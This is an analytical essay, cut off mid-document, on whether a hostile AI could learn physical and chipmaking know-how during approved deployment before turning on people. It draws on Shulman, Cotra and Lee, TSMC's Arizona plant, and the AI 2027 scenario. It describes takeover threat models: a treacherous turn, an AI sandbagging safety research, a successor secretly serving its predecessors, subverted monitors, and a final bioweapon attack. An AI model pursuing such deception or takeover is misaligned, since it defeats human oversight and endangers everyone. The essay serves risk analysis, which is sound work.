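# Can AI learn physical know-how in sanctioned work before it turns hostile?

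## The delay argument and the reply that the learning comes first

A future artificial intelligence (AI) that tried to take control from people would need chips, electricity and machines. These come from factories and power stations that people run, and much of that work takes practical skill. According to the delay argument, a hostile AI would need a long period of physical practice before it could act against people, which would give them time to respond. The reply is that the AI may get its practice earlier, in sanctioned deployment, which means work that an AI does with the approval of its developer, its customer and the law. This practice would not look suspicious because it would be part of an ordinary job.

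The two sides disagree about the response window, which is the time between the first sign of danger that people could recognise and the point when it is too late to act. The window is long if an AI shows its hostility before it starts to practise, but it may be short if the AI practises first, even if the practice takes just as long.

### Skill that nobody can fully write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a machinist's feel for a cut. Its best-known statement comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, his first example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi also described a pianist who falters once he attends to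 his fingers, so trying to spell out a skill can even spoil it. He thought such skills pass from master to apprentice by example. The delay argument relies on physical know-how, the part of tacit knowledge that concerns handling things.

The sociologist Harry Collins documented the effect in laboratories. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he talked to physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of them got one to work from written sources alone, and consulting a go-between who had never built the device didn't help. The groups that succeeded had all dealt with someone who had built one, usually over some time, and a few other groups failed even with that contact. An AI that has read every paper about a manufacturing process starts in roughly the same position as those physicists.

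Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and cycling involves all three. Balance is somatic because the rider's body has to learn it, and knowing the physics isn't enough to stay upright. An owner has relational knowledge if they know that their bicycle drops its chain in the lowest gear and could tell a borrower, but haven't thought to. Riding through city traffic is collective because it takes a sense of what drivers there expect from a cyclist, which differs from city to city and which people learn only by sharing the road.

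An AI could get much relational knowledge by asking, or from sensors and logs. Somatic knowledge takes practice with a body, but a control program that one robot has learned can run on another of the same make, whereas a cyclist can't transfer her sense of balance to another person. Collective knowledge looks the hardest to acquire. Chuma and colleagues describe a computer memory meant to mirror Polanyi's ideas, and they find counterparts in it for relational and somatic knowledge but none for collective knowledge. Other designs may differ. But if collective knowledge comes only from taking part, an AI that a factory has accepted as a colleague is far better placed to acquire it than one that has to hide.

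### Why practice might take decades

The delay argument took a clear form in 2022. That June, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for his pessimism, sketched how an AI might kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker to obtain a microscopic factory that builds deadly self-copying machines. Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) objects that the AI in this sketch goes from design to working weapon without the trial and error that human inventors need.

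He backs this with history. For technologies with little earlier work behind them, Sokolsky counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, 40 from Einstein's relativity paper to the atomic bomb, and 36 from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine based on it. Lockheed Martin designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but he sets these cases aside because each built on decades of earlier work. An AI might think far faster than any of these inventors, but Sokolsky expects it to keep something like the human pace because it would still depend on human hands for its experiments. He also points to the pencil, whose wood, graphite, lacquer and rubber come through a supply chain that employs tens of millions of people. An AI that wanted to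 outlive humanity would have to replace all that labour.

For the more concrete half of the case, Sokolsky quotes at length a commenter with the username anonymousaisafety, who says that no factory on Earth runs without people. An AI therefore could not simply hack a factory and make what it liked, as internet forums often suggest. Even a highly automated factory makes a specific set of products, needs physical adjustment to make anything else, and relies on workers to load raw material, carry half-finished goods between lines, and test or assemble the result. The AI would first need a fully automated, fully configurable factory, which someone would have to build with today's machinery while waiting for parts to be delivered. Buying a factory or bribing its owner would help little, because the assembly lines would still need retooling. Some processes are also slow. Anonymousaisafety estimates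 that a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to finished product, and someone would have to design and install faster machines to shorten that time, because better software would not be enough.

Sokolsky therefore predicts "at least 30 years of effort" before an AI could comfortably rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

The number is less reliable than the reasoning about factories. One commenter objected that some of the historical gaps, such as the one for submarines, include long stretches when hardly anyone was working on the problem. The gaps also end at mass production, so they reflect demand as well as difficulty. And they concern inventions, whereas an AI that took over existing industry would have to master things that people already do every day. Another commenter agreed that an AI would need trial and error but doubted it would be as slow as people. This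 commenter thought that secrecy might hold it back badly, but that with human cooperation it should learn significantly faster than people do. If so, an AI would learn faster in approved work than in secret.

The delay argument mixes two delays, one from missing skill and one from missing machines, and anonymousaisafety writes mostly about the machines. A reply therefore has to explain where the robots come from as well as how AI gains tacit knowledge.

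In Sokolsky's own forecast, the learning comes first. He has human-level AI arrive around 2040, followed by a few years of peaceful coexistence in which people mock the researchers who warned of danger. The AI then spends decades persuading humanity to let it run the supply chains and conduct complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards. Once everything is in place, it removes the humans. His thirty years are therefore years of sanctioned deployment. He hopes that people will use the time to manage AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully, but in his story they don't, because nothing alarms them. He and the people who make the reply agree on the order of events, but they differ over how long the learning lasts and whether anyone would act during it.

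### How the learning could come first

A precursor of the reply appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers create a first system, the system improves itself, it hides its aims while it gathers the means to carry them out, and then it acts in the open. Chapter 8 develops this idea as the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it grows smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. A reviewer on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) called the chapter the most important in the book but expected critics to latch onto some of its reasoning.

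An AI could cooperate at first and turn hostile later without having a hidden grudge or changing its goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI forum LessWrong, explains that below a certain level of capability, an agent does best by coordinating and trading with others, and may seem to have their interests at heart. Above that level, it can get more by force and can resist operators who try to shut it down.

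Manual skill plays little part in Bostrom's account, in which developers test the AI in a closed environment, see good behaviour and let it out. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later described the physical side of the argument in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman supposes that AI systems have already subverted the computers meant to control them, without anyone knowing. They could act early, with cyberattacks or engineered diseases, or wait while people build more chip factories, computers and robots, until the industrial and military machinery under AI control far exceeds everything that people control directly. The takeover then happens when people give an order and the machines do not obey it. Shulman thinks people would authorise the build-up themselves because each rival power would fear being left behind.

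In the first half of his conversation with Patel, Shulman described how the machines and the skill might arrive. Good robot hands are scarce, partly because nobody has had the software to use them. The world makes only some hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but over 60 million vehicles. Shulman estimates that car makers' capacity, measured by mass, would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year, and American industry's conversion in the Second World War shows that factories can switch products within a few years. In the meantime, an AI could use a smartphone and a headset to tell untrained workers how to move. It could also run many cars and robots at once and use the results to control them better. Shulman thinks the robots could out-produce human manual labour in less than a year, and that their number could then double within months.

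Shulman's estimate of months is far shorter than Sokolsky's thirty years because the two start from different assumptions. Shulman assumes that AI has already far surpassed human researchers and that society devotes its car industry to the task. Without those assumptions, it would take longer. On either timeline, though, the AI learns with permission.

Patel raised the delay argument with Shulman by asking whether dependence on complex global supply chains would make the AIs easier to disrupt. Shulman's answer was roughly "a little" if the main supply chains are building everything the AIs need and the AIs don't reveal their intentions. The dependence helps more if they reveal them early. Shulman thought the main protection was the chance to regulate beforehand, while the chip supply chain is still concentrated in a few places.

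Other writers start from what an AI would need to survive without people, and conclude that it would need robots. A LessWrong contributor argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI, unlike humans, needs constant electricity, so it stays vulnerable until robots can run everything. In the scenario described there, an AI takes over one country through human puppets, spends about a year building robots that build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and only then attacks. Ajeya Cotra's answer to the tacit knowledge objection follows the same line of thought, as does the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the AI acts only after robots are built.

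### Five steps that must all hold

As a general claim the reply is too loose to test. It breaks into five narrower ones:

1. *Opportunity*: approved work includes the skills that a hostile AI would need.
2. *Retention*: what a system practises at work becomes a lasting ability of the system that might later act.
3. *Transfer*: a skill learned in one setting works in another setting or for another purpose.
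4. *Patience*: the system behaves well throughout.
5. *Unnoticed learning*: the people who see the learning do not take it as a warning.

The reply needs all five, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

AI seems likely to get the chance to learn welding or driving in sanctioned work. It is less clear that AI would get to practise running an industrial system without people, which the delay argument emphasizes most. Customers pay for cheaper factories, but few have a reason to pay for one that could keep running if humans died out. A smaller doubt is that an AI directing a worker's hands through one of Shulman's headsets practises giving directions, and may not learn the feel of the job.

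Developers often replace AI models, so the model that learned in the factory may be gone by the time another turns hostile. Its experience can still carry over if the developer trains its successor on the same records. Software is also easy to copy. Shulman contrasted a new chip, which can run an existing AI as soon as someone loads the file, with a human child, who has to learn everything from scratch.

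If human trades are a guide, physical skills often transfer poorly, since a good baker can't necessarily do plumbing. Anonymousaisafety's point that an automated line makes one set of products may also apply to the software that runs it, and a robot that has packed boxes for a year may have learned only about those boxes. But most robot makers hope that one model trained on many tasks will learn a new one quickly.

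Even the people most worried about AI disagree about whether a hostile system would wait. Shulman explained that an AI with aims of its own has a reason to behave well in training, because training would otherwise alter those aims. But he said it also has reasons to act early, because later models may replace it, rival AIs may strike first, and every month of waiting adds a chance of discovery. He called conspiring under training "astonishingly difficult", because the system must do well at whatever people evaluate, which could include plans for putting down a robot rebellion. In 2023 he put the odds of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, and this difficulty was one reason he didn't put them higher.

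Patience as defined here does not require a plot. A system could do honest work for years, learn a trade from it, and acquire hostile aims only afterwards, through later training or because its situation changed. Shulman's point about the hardship of conspirators does not apply to this version, and tests for hidden intentions during the learning would not rule it out. This version does require that the change of aims come late and that nobody catch it.

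The strongest challenge to the fifth step comes from the LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure, which claims that a conventional robot build-up "will be visible and attacked before completion". But the post allows an exception for a world already full of robots, with one in every household. The response to a build-up therefore depends on what people think it is for, as well as whether they see it. A secret robot factory would alarm anyone who found it, while licensed factories might get tax credits. An AI's physical learning can go unnoticed in the open if people take it for ordinary business.

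It is unclear what would make them read it otherwise. In the comments on *Contra EY*, one person doubted that humanity would last more than a year after AI could plan and reason as well as most accountants. When the discussion turned to a bet, someone asked for an unambiguous sign that would change minds about the speed of a takeover early enough to be useful. The reply began, "I'm not sure I can think of one." A blog discussion proves little, but people may well miss a warning that nobody can describe in advance.

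The steps of opportunity, retention and transfer can fail partially. If approved work teaches half of what is needed, half of the delay remains. The steps of patience and unnoticed learning fail more abruptly, because one early act of sabotage, or one regulator who understands the logs, could restore most of the delay at once.

### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are invented to show how these factors combine. Suppose that an AI would need 18 months of physical practice to carry out a hostile plan, that approved work offers 80% of that practice, and that the AI retains 90% of what it practises there. It would then complete 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the learning before anyone had cause for alarm, leaving 18 × 0.28, or about 5 months.

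If *T* is the number of months needed, and *o*, *r* and *t* are the shares that opportunity, retention and transfer supply, then *T*(1 − *o* × *r* × *t*) months remain. The example implicitly sets *t* to 1. If only half of the retained skill carried over to the new purpose, 18 × (1 − 0.36), or about 11.5 months, would remain. Because the shares multiply, one low share brings back much of the delay even if the others are high.

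Even with the right shares, the calculation could mislead because it treats every month of practice as alike. The skills that approved work leaves out may be the hardest to learn, such as restarting a failed power grid or keeping a factory running without suppliers. If those skills took three times as long as the calculation assumes, the five months would become fifteen. The estimate could also be too long. Ten robots that practise at once and pool what they learn, known as fleet learning, might get through five months of practice in about two weeks.

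Some practice cannot be divided up like that, though. anonymousaisafety estimates that a chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to make, so five months is enough for one production run at the fast end of that range and not quite enough at the slow end. Having a thousand copies of the AI watch the line would not shorten the run. If the AI had to see the finished chips, correct a fault and try again, it would need several runs one after another, which alone could take a year or more.

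The time people have to respond starts with a sign they could recognise, so it can be shorter or longer than the five months of remaining practice. The last stretch of practice may look like more of the same work, which would leave them less than five months, or no time at all. If someone reads the signs correctly in the fourth month of approved work, people have about fourteen months.

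## Chip factories: can automation capture what the engineers know?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared overnight, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. He made the point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee said that thousands of people in Taiwan handle very specific things, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from developing a particular fault. An AI that had lost those people would be in the same position as the rest of humanity.

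Much of what the engineers know is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, so an AI could collect a good deal of it by asking them while they are at work, but not after they are gone.

Cotra gave two answers. Developers may already have used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach AI systems the engineers' know-how, because automating those jobs is profitable. Alternatively, AI may become so good at learning in general that it could work out how to run the factories from textbooks and efficient experiments.

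How AI acquires this know-how affects the response window. If developers have trained it on the job, it learns during sanctioned deployment. If it relies on trial and error, it could learn after an attack, when nobody is left to make use of the delay. That would be risky for the AI. A chip takes months to make, by anonymousaisafety's estimate, so the AI would have to keep the power on and run on its existing chips through every failed batch. An AI that cared about its own survival would have good reason to practise before attacking.

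### Whether automating the engineers would pay

Cotra's answer about training assumes someone will pay for it, and Lee wasn't sure anyone would. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested it would be hugely valuable to run TSMC's factories without staff. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's AI chips. Lee asked whether people were really the bottleneck, and whether a factory that saved thousands of salaries would also run much faster. He supposed chipmakers had already automated most routine tasks and still needed people to fix machines, often at night, with knowledge that is hard to find in America.

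Cotra replied that the gain would come mainly from more factories, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable and accepted that people would try to automate whatever work limits chip production.

TSMC's finances support Cotra on the size of the potential gain. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports revenue of $40.2 billion for a single quarter. *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, by Dylan Patel, Steven Lee and Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025), puts the company's workforce at more than 83,000. If the average employee cost $100,000 a year, an assumed figure, the payroll would be about $2.1 billion a quarter, or 5% of revenue. A 5% rise in output would therefore bring in about as much as dismissing everyone would save, before subtracting the cost of making the extra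 chips.

It is less clear that a shortage of engineers limits output. On TSMC's July 2026 call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching full volume now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang told Wen-Yee Lee and Ben Blanchard of Reuters that month that the limits in Arizona included the number of construction workers and the available infrastructure. But Associated Press' *Community Colleges Rush to Expand Semiconductor Training as Chips Labor Shortage Looms* (2026) reports a warning from Shari Liss of the industry group SEMI that American chipmakers could lack as many as 157,000 workers by 2030. Chipmakers therefore have a reason to automate skilled work, but even if they needed no engineers, they would still have to wait for builders and permits.

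### Self-sufficient AI and the two forecasts

The debate began with self-sufficient AI, a milestone that Cotra had proposed in a January 2026 post. It means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Later it would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

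Cotra chose the milestone because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy themselves. She stresses that it is a late milestone, since AIs could take control of the world earlier if they could persuade or force some people to keep the machines running.

Cotra's definition counts what people have deployed as well as what AI is capable of. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra sees counting deployment as an advantage, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years, and expects older AI systems to have automated much of the work by then. If she is right, the opportunity step holds almost by default. Retention looks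 weaker, at least for now, because AI agents, as she noted in January, lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

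Cotra's forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence while companies automate physical and software work in parallel. She suspects that poor software, more than poor hardware, keeps humanoid robots from being useful. If so, better software could make existing robots useful. She also leaves room for a route without robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work that leads to microscopic self-copying machines.

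Lee doubts that the robots' bodies are good enough, especially their hands and durability, and he has seen how slowly driverless cars and sidewalk delivery robots spread even after they worked. He expects that once someone builds a humanoid robot with every human ability, it will still take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He also thinks specialised machines will usually do 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person, and that this remaining work is scattered across the world. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there.

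Most of these reasons concern machines. Lee expects that an AI could run a whole society by directing willing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. An AI that could do this would already know enough to tell people what to do, so Cotra and Lee disagree less about know-how than their forecasts of 10 and 50 years suggest. Lee also has doubts about the tacit knowledge of chipmaking, but he said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

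### What people had to carry to Arizona

TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, comes closest to testing Lee's thought experiment. The company had the machines, the documents and the money, but it had to establish its know-how where few people could make advanced chips. Unlike the survivors in Lee's story, it could also send its own experts.

TSMC moved workers in both directions between Taiwan and Arizona. From April 2021, hundreds of young American recruits spent 12 to 18 months at its plant in Tainan to bring the know-how home, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). In 2024 the magazine Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and found that the training had often gone badly. Meetings and documents were in Chinese, and the Americans mostly watched. One of them compared it to watching a teacher solve 500 maths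 problems on the blackboard and then failing the test. When the magazine visited the Arizona plant, TSMC had brought about half of its roughly 2,200 workers from Taiwan.

In mid-2023, TSMC postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. Its chairman said he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). Construction unions complained of safety hazards and wondered whether the company wanted an excuse to bring in cheap labour. Missing know-how therefore explains only part of the delay.

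The builders had trouble too. C.M. Lai, who led the American business of UIS, a Taiwanese firm that builds plants for TSMC, said he had underestimated how detailed the blueprints had to be, according to Taiwan News. American contractors may have needed the blueprints to spell out what Taiwanese contractors knew from habit, although different building rules could also explain the need for more detail.

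In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that the plant's early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Dylan Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the comparison. TSMC had already made chips with the same process in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had found the best settings before they passed them on. And most of Arizona's early chips were small, at around 100 square millimetres, while the Tainan plant was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800 square millimetres.

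Size matters because a single defect can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest textbook model, the share of good chips is *e* raised to the power −*D* × *A*, where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. If *D* were 0.1, about 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones. Real chips can tolerate some defects, so the gap is probably narrower, but it could still easily account for a four-point difference unless TSMC compared similar products.

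By July 2026, Huang had told Reuters that yields in Arizona were "as good as" those at the flagship plant in Taiwan. This is the company's own account, but the plant has also become profitable, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

About three and a half years passed between the first trainees' arrival in Tainan and the announcement about yields. The learning may have taken less time, since the engineers spent part of that period waiting for a building to be finished. The case suggests that chipmaking know-how can move in a few years when experts go with it. It doesn't refute Lee's estimate of "decades", because Lee assumes that no experts are left. Patel and colleagues also write that it would take decades to restore advanced chipmaking "from zero", but they don't explain how much would be lost, so their estimate isn't independent support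 for Lee's.

Engineers must transfer the know-how again for each new process. Huang said that TSMC must introduce its newest processes in Taiwan, where researchers and factory staff work closely together, and can consider moving them abroad only once they are stable. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (December 2025) described Arizona engineers going to Taiwan to train for the next two generations of chips.

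A hostile AI might not need those generations. It could survive for a long time on chips made with an established process, so Wei's five to seven years would matter little to it. TSMC already makes AI chips, so the AI wouldn't have to retool a factory to make something new, contrary to what anonymousaisafety expected. It would have to keep an existing line running, which is easier than developing a new process.

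### How much of the work machines do in 2026

Machines already carry the wafers at TSMC's Arizona site. About 700 sealed containers move along overhead tracks from one tool to the next, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), a report on a TSMC video about the site. About 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff work there, according to the same video.

A TSMC advertisement for a job in Arizona describes the work of some of these engineers. They look for the sources of defects, design and carry out experiments, and watch measurements from the line for early signs of trouble. This is the kind of work Lee had in mind when he said the routine tasks were probably automated already. Part of it is reading data, which an AI could do without a body, but it would need one to open a machine and replace a part.

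The factory's records may also be unreliable training data. Five former American employees of TSMC told Rest of World that engineers sometimes falsified or selected data to please managers and customers, or to get through their work. TSMC did not respond to the magazine's detailed questions. If the claim is true, an AI trained only on the factory's files would learn some things the engineers knew to be false, and would need to check them against finished chips.

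Some of the know-how is also outside the factory. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on the supplier Linde in Arizona. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at Linde's facility that sent impure gas into TSMC's factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. An AI that had learned everything inside the factory would still depend on people who knew how to run the gas plant.

### Who keeps the learned skill

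Even if an AI learns the engineers' work, it may not be the one that later turns hostile. TSMC guards what its engineers know. Trainees in Tainan handed over their phones and passed through metal detectors, and the company forbade staff to upload work documents to Google, even to translate them. Since 2013 it has recorded employees' innovations in a register of trade secrets, and TrendForce (2025) describes a newer centre that also monitors for leaks. An AI company that trains general models on text and code would see little of this knowledge.

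TSMC could train a system on its own data. That system might become excellent at tracing defects on TSMC's lines without learning anything about power stations, or even about a rival's chip factory. TSMC could also hire a general model from an AI company under a contract that keeps factory data out of the developer's training. The model would use the know-how at work, but later versions would not inherit it. In either case, the general model that people worry about would not retain what the engineers know.

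A pessimist can answer that firms may share their data if doing so pays. In The Star's *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says* (2025), TSMC's lawyer said that 20 Taiwanese firms had adopted the company's system and that it planned to market the system in Europe and the United States. TSMC would be selling a way to manage secrets without sharing its own. Makers of chip machines may have more data to pool, because they can serve several chipmakers at once.

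Cotra suggests another route, in which AI companies try to buy into any parts of the supply chain that are slow to automate, or build their own. An early test is Terafab, a chip-factory project of Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company. In October 2026, Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing cooperation with Terafab but insisted that TSMC must operate any joint factory, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). The talks haven't finished, but if TSMC operates the factory, Musk could pay for it without getting the know-how used to run it.

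Secrecy offers less protection if the hostile AI can break into computers. A narrow system is a file or a service on a network, so a general AI could steal it or give it orders without learning the trade. TSMC's monitoring might catch the theft. The AI would also need the equivalent systems from machine makers and gas suppliers, and each break-in would raise the chance of discovery. Divided ownership therefore lengthens the response window as long as no single AI has learned every job in the industry, even if different AIs have together learned them all.

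### Counting the people AI still needs

Near the end of the debate, Cotra proposed that someone map everything that keeps today's AI running, including the people, machines and power plants. The map would show how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that AI still needs tens of millions of people. She would track that number as it shrinks, because she thinks it matters a great deal whether a takeover would require a million people or a thousand. If it required only hundreds or thousands, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

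No one seems to have made such a count, and the Arizona site shows why it would be hard. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* reports more than 3,000 employees there, along with 5,000 to 6,000 construction workers on an average day. Today's AI could keep running without the builders, but an AI population would need them to grow. Whoever made the count would also have to decide whether to include the staff at Linde, the quartz miners, and the people who grow food for all of them.

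Growth in output could hide a fall in the number of people needed per chip. If TSMC doubled its output and increased its workforce by half, the number of people per chip would fall by a quarter. The count would have to be for a fixed amount of AI, as Cotra implied when she asked how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size.

Headcount could also lag behind the learning. A factory may keep all 3,000 of its staff while an AI beside them learns to trace the same defects. Headcount would stay level for years, then drop quickly once the company trusted the system, when most of the learning would already be over.

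Cotra's distinction between specialists and people whom an AI can direct suggests a better measure, which would count separately the people whose knowledge AI cannot replace and the people who only provide physical labor. The first number should fall earlier, as AI learns what the specialists know, and the second should fall when robots arrive. A government could ask chipmakers for both numbers, although the firms would probably treat a list of tasks that only certain people can do as a trade secret. Even if the numbers were published, a fall might not alarm anyone, because it would look like good news in an industry that expects to be 157,000 workers short, unless people had agreed beforehand on the number at which they would act.

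Arizona may provide a rougher sign without any new survey. TrendForce reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went there on three-year assignments, and many are now near the end of them. The second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to NOWnews. If that plant or a later one matched Taiwan's yields with far fewer visiting experts, and local training didn't explain it, AI might be supplying some of the know-how that people used to supply. This could become visible years before the payroll shrank.

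## AI 2027: a scenario in which the AI acts only after robots are built

Cotra asked how many people an AI population still needs. A hostile AI that needed millions of people could wait and let them build their own replacements. This happens in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best people at every mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote and published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

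The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They called the story their best guess, but a guess this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth having even if any one of them was unlikely.

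### The race ending by date

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, so each of its models speeds up work on the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and does not share the goals OpenBrain tried to give it. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because OpenBrain will trust it with more work, including the design of its successor, as long as it looks obedient.

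OpenBrain's safety researchers more or less catch it anyway. They find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when random noise is added to their internal activity, as if the copies had been using some of their effort to do it badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

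The story then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that don't work and carries on.

By December 2027, Agent-4 has built Agent-5 to serve its own interests, and senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup already. It holds back because people could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Agent-5 hopes to spread through space and loses very little by waiting, so it cares more about reliability than speed.

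In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building factories generations ahead of anything they know. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

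In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs it replaces. Medicine cures most diseases and poverty ends. Everyone knows that the machines could overpower people, but their trust grows with each week that passes without trouble. Consensus-1 waits longer than a human plotter would, because its odds of success improve as it gains power.

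By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones. Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

### Control ends before the factories exist

The scenario is consistent with the delay argument about machines. Even a superintelligence waits two and a half years between rejecting a coup and attacking, and it spends much of that time acquiring robots and factories with human help. But the delay does not protect people. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, and the zones open only in 2028. The AI then learns in public how to run industry, from people who are well paid to teach it, but by then noticing this would no longer help.

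The first recognisable sign of danger comes in September 2027, when researchers find the odd results from Agent-4. That leaves about three months to respond, and events in factories do not affect the length of this window. This reverses the order in the reply to the delay argument, because a front-page story alarms people before the AI learns its trades.

The December date is open to doubt. People are still building the zones' factories in 2028, and they could stop. The date rests on a judgement that nobody with authority would order them to, because Agent-5 advises most senior officials and has subverted the systems that monitor it. People who give warnings also look foolish because earlier scares about AI came to nothing. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that the story would still be plausible if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is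 hard to reconcile with a plot in which it keeps a government's trust for years, although the arms race is much of the reason officials are persuaded. If an AI were less successful at keeping that trust, the window could stay open through 2028 and perhaps until robots replaced the workers.

### What the story argues for and what it takes for granted

Of the five steps, AI 2027 treats patience most carefully. Its plot is a treacherous turn that addresses each of Shulman's reasons for an AI to act early. Agent-4 avoids replacement by designing its successor to serve it. The rival Chinese AI makes a deal instead of striking first. Discovery is the weak point, since the researchers do discover Agent-4, and it survives only because the committee doesn't stop it. In the other ending, the same evidence leads to a narrow vote that ends its plans.

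In AI 2027, the arms race gives the AI an opportunity to learn physical know-how in sanctioned work. As noted earlier, few customers may pay for industry that could run without people, but governments preparing for war might. People see the factories but think they are for defence and prosperity, so they may not notice what the AI is learning there.

AI 2027 mostly assumes that its AIs retain what they learn. From January 2027, OpenBrain updates its model every day on newly generated data, and Agent-5's 400,000 copies share a memory bank, so lessons from one building site would presumably reach all of them. But Agent-5 directs the first factories, whereas Consensus-1, a new system on new chips, carries out the attack. AI 2027 explains how Consensus-1 gets its predecessors' goals, but not how it gets their experience. The older AIs could hand over their records, so this gap does not invalidate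 the scenario.

AI 2027's largest assumption is that Agent-5's abilities transfer to other fields. OpenBrain trains it mainly for AI research, but it can quickly teach itself to surpass the top experts in other fields from easily available materials. AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that by mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, and that some people briefly remain better at niche skills. In the scenario, Agent-5 makes up for this by having read every book, reasoning at enormous length and learning faster than any human. However, the laser builders Collins studied could not learn what they needed from reading alone.

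Kokotajlo defended the assumption in a September 2025 interview, when Luisa Rodriguez asked how sure he was that capable robots could arrive so soon. He expected superintelligent AI to learn to operate robots incredibly fast, since by definition it would learn from data at least as efficiently as people do. He thought that making enough robots would be the tighter limit. His conclusion about learning follows if "superintelligence" means a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person, but it remains uncertain whether automating AI research would produce such a system.

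### Why industry might lag behind research

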